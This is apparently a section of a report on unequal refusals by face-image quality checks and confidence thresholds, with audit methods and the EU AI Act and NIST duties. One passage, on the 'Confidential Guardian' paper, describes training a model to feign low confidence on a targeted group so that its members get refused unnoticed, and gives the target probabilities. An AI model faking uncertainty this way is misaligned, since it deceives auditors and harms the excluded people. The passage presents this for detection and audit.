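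Later work supports the finding on brightness. According to Busch, Utcke and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 real-world images of the kind used on identity documents. *A Skin Tone Annotated Face Image Dataset for Studying Demographic Variability* (Busch, Kibler and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among those that found that measures of brightness, exposure and natural colour varied strongly with skin tone. *Demographic Differentials in Face Image Quality* (Dörsch, Merkle and colleagues, 2025) found that people with darker skin tended to have more pictures discarded on exposure and brightness measures, in both real and artificial images.

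Studies agree less about the overall score. Kabbani and colleagues saw no noticeable difference by skin tone, but NIST's results for OFIQ, which appear in the ISO report, show slightly low scores for West Africans of both sexes and for East African women. Busch, Kibler and colleagues photographed 80 people in a studio at five exposure levels and measured their skin with a colorimeter, an instrument that records colour under its own light. Darker skin classes had lower median scores and a wider spread. This design separates the effect of skin tone from that of lighting better than found photographs could, although only 19 of the 80 people were women and nobody fell into the darkest class.

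A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in refusals. The ISO report tests a fairness measure based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. A fairness of 1 means that all groups have the same average score. Three hypothetical groups with average scores of 76.6, 89.4 and 90.2 get a fairness of 0.95, which sounds nearly perfect. But if the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, a cut-off of 70 refuses about 9 percent of the first group and almost nobody in the other two. The ISO group noticed that the measure was too lenient and suggested cubing the result or giving low scores more weight. An auditor who knows the cut-off can instead report the share of each group that falls below it.

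The face recognition company IDEMIA (2024) used this more direct method on OFIQ. It set each limit so that 1 percent of men's pictures failed, then counted the women's pictures that failed at the same limit, and did the same for lighter and darker skin. It concluded that the overall score and the measure of neutral expression were biased against women, and that the brightness measures did much worse on darker skin. Kabbani and colleagues had found no clear gender difference in the overall score or the expression measure. IDEMIA sells competing software. It also assumed that groups with more refusals have more false refusals, which isn't always true. If one group's pictures come from a badly lit office, the check may be right to refuse them.

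Glasses cause the same problem even when there is no difference in skin. OFIQ's check for covered faces counts clear lenses as covering. In a test on 85 unobstructed frontal faces, 25 of them with clear glasses, the measured covering reached almost 15 percent for people with glasses. Yet the glasses made no significant difference to the similarity scores. If the kiosk used this software, the illustrative limit of 4 percent covering given earlier would therefore refuse many people with glasses. Older people wear glasses more often, so an auditor may first notice the fault as a difference between age groups.

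Developers can fix some of these faults by measuring exposure on the white of the eye, which varies little with skin tone, or by training the quality software on a balanced range of skin tones. To find the faults, auditors need to know each person's demographic group. The standard for testing demographic differences, ISO/IEC 19795-10, advises against inferring this from the face picture. Geradts tried a program that predicts group membership and abandoned it because it was right only 54 percent of the time. Asking people is more reliable, but the auditor has to explain why a camera test requires their ethnicity.

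### When refusing widens the gap

Even with a fair scope check, a confidence check can help some groups more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five datasets in which an unreliable clue usually points to the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often already have a drainage tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, who most need the diagnosis.

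Refusing the least confident answers raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. When the model judged how two sentences relate and refused half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for this group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next-worst group. On three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the model refused more cases. On the task of recognising hair colour in photographs, it fell steadily, because the model was most confident in its wrong answers for that group.

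Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At a threshold *τ*, the model answers correctly when the margin is at least *τ*, wrongly when it is −*τ* or less, and refuses in between. Suppose the margins of three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages. With a threshold of 1, the results are:

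| Average margin | Accuracy with no refusals | Share answered | Accuracy after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 33% | 65% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 33% | 35% |

The gap in accuracy between the first two groups grows from 26 to 31 points, and the second group also gets fewer answers. The third group's accuracy starts below 50 percent, and refusals lower it further. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric curves with a certain regular shape, including the bell curve, refusals raise accuracy if it starts above 50 percent and lower it if it starts below.

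They conclude that developers should make accuracy similar across groups before adding refusals. When they used group labels to train models for similar accuracy, refusing low-confidence cases improved accuracy for every group. Their tasks did not include face matching, and on clear pictures a good matcher is right far more than half the time for every group. The warning applies better to blurred or turned faces, where a matcher may be very confident and wrong about particular kinds of people. An auditor can check for this by plotting accuracy against coverage for each group.

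### Whether refusal protects the people it excludes

Unequal refusals could be defended on the grounds that the groups refused more often may also suffer more false matches. Geradts's results give this some support. False match rates hardly differed between groups on artificial passport photos, but on security-camera stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces, and very rare for European ones. A police search that refused such pictures would spare many innocent people from suspicion, disproportionately those from the groups with the most false matches.

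But this is a reason to refuse poor pictures of everyone, not to refuse a well-lit picture of a dark-skinned person because the software mistakes skin for shadow. It is also a stronger reason in some uses than in others. In a police search, the person in the probe image is usually a suspect, and refusing protects strangers in the database. At a passport gate, refusing delays the traveller and mainly protects people whose passports an impostor might use.

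Refusing poor-quality pictures would also leave much of the gap between groups. When Geradts adjusted the scores of different-person pairs for image quality, gender, age and features such as glasses, the effect of ancestry fell only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. In one set of good-quality real photographs of celebrities, the highest false-match rate for any group was still 6 to 19 times the lowest.

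A confidence check can protect these groups the least. If a developer converts scores to likelihood ratios with one formula for everyone, the ratios come out too high for the groups with the most false matches, by a factor of about two on camera stills and video. In the earlier example, where half of all comparisons are true matches and the system requires a ratio of at least 99, a match at that limit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong for most people. For someone whose ratio is twice what it should be, the chance is 2 percent, and the system should have refused. Geradts reduced the differences between groups without using group labels, by comparing each picture with a fixed collection of other faces and adjusting its scores. One version of this method halved the spread in likelihood ratios on the artificial video. But on a small set of real surveillance pictures, the same version gave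 4 to 7 percent of different-person pairs a ratio that favoured a match, so it needs its own validation before use.

### Refusing people on purpose

The unfair refusals discussed so far were accidental, but they can also be deliberate. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow review with burdensome demands. Many give up, and a regulator who counts rejections sees nothing unusual because the lender never formally rejected them.

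The idea of training a model to fake its doubts came up earlier, and this paper gives the method. Outside the targeted group, the company trains the model normally. Inside the group, it trains the model towards a nearly flat set of probabilities that still slightly favours the right answer. With *C* possible answers and a small constant *ε*, the targets are

- right answer: *ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*
- each other answer: (1 − *ε*)/*C*

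In one experiment, researchers took a model that sorted face photographs into 12 age bands and lowered its confidence on white men. With *ε* at 0.15, the target probability for this group was 22 percent for the right band and 7 percent for each of the others. A rule that refuses anything below 30 percent confidence would then turn away most white men. Accuracy for the group barely moved, from 61.7 to 61.8 percent, so an audit of accuracy alone would not detect the lowered confidence.

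The deception shows up when someone compares confidence with results. An auditor runs labelled examples through the model, groups the answers by confidence, and calculates how far each group's accuracy is from its average confidence. The usual summary weights each gap by the share of examples in the group:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

In the age experiment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.067 to 0.173, and the gap in the confidence band the attack targeted was 0.33. Rabanser and colleagues make the auditor's test stricter by requiring the gap in every band to stay below a public limit, so a model with a large gap in one band fails even if its average is low.

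A company might refuse to hand over its model, or show the auditor a different one. The proposed check uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. The company first commits to a model so that it can't switch later. It then proves that this model produced the confidence figures for the auditor's examples, and whether every band stayed below the limit.

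Rabanser and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data for each face photograph, so 1,000 photographs would take almost four days on the laptop they used. For a small model that makes credit decisions, the proof takes less than half a second per applicant.

The auditor's examples also have to include members of any group the model might be targeting. If they contain no white men, for instance, the test can't detect how the model treats white men. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed members of the targeted group from the examples. A failed test doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often badly calibrated by accident. An honest company could therefore fail, but this should trouble it less than it might seem, since people who are refused needlessly need a remedy whatever the cause.

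The larger gap is that this check covers only confidence scores. An operator who wants to exclude dark-skinned customers could leave the matcher unchanged and tighten the brightness limit, or make the second attempt unpleasant for everyone the camera refuses. A proof about the model would not reveal either tactic. The audit of false refusals by group would reveal the tightened limit, and tracking refused cases to the end would reveal the unpleasant second attempt.

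### What the rules require

NIST carried the idea of knowledge limits into its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework asks them to document a system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output, and to show that the system can fail safely, particularly when it has to operate beyond those limits. It does not prescribe a test or an acceptable failure rate, and what counts as a safe failure differs between a passport gate and a moving car.

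The European Union's AI Act makes similar duties binding for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that identifies people at a distance by searching a database. Software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be is excluded, so many one-to-one face checks are not covered. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid relying too much on its output, and override or stop it. For identification at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup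 and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve the latter.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains all three articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make it easier to audit whom a system refuses.

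An organisation that has followed the test procedure already holds most of the evidence it would need:

| Duty | Evidence from the audit |
|---|---|
| NIST framework: document the knowledge limits | The table of stated conditions, with versions and test dates |
| NIST framework: fail safely beyond them | Missed limits for each condition and for the held-back inputs, and what happened to refused cases |
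| Article 13: instructions on accuracy and limits | Error rates with refusals counted as failures, overall and by group |
| Article 14: human oversight | The wording of alerts, the override log, and tests of the people who take over |
| Article 15: accuracy and robustness | Errors on accepted pictures, and results before and after each update |

Neither the framework nor the three articles expressly require a system to refuse inputs outside its tested conditions, and neither sets a maximum rate for false refusals or missed limits. A buyer who wants those protections should put them in the contract, including maximum rates for both errors under each condition, a new test after every update, and the right to choose the held-back inputs without telling the supplier.
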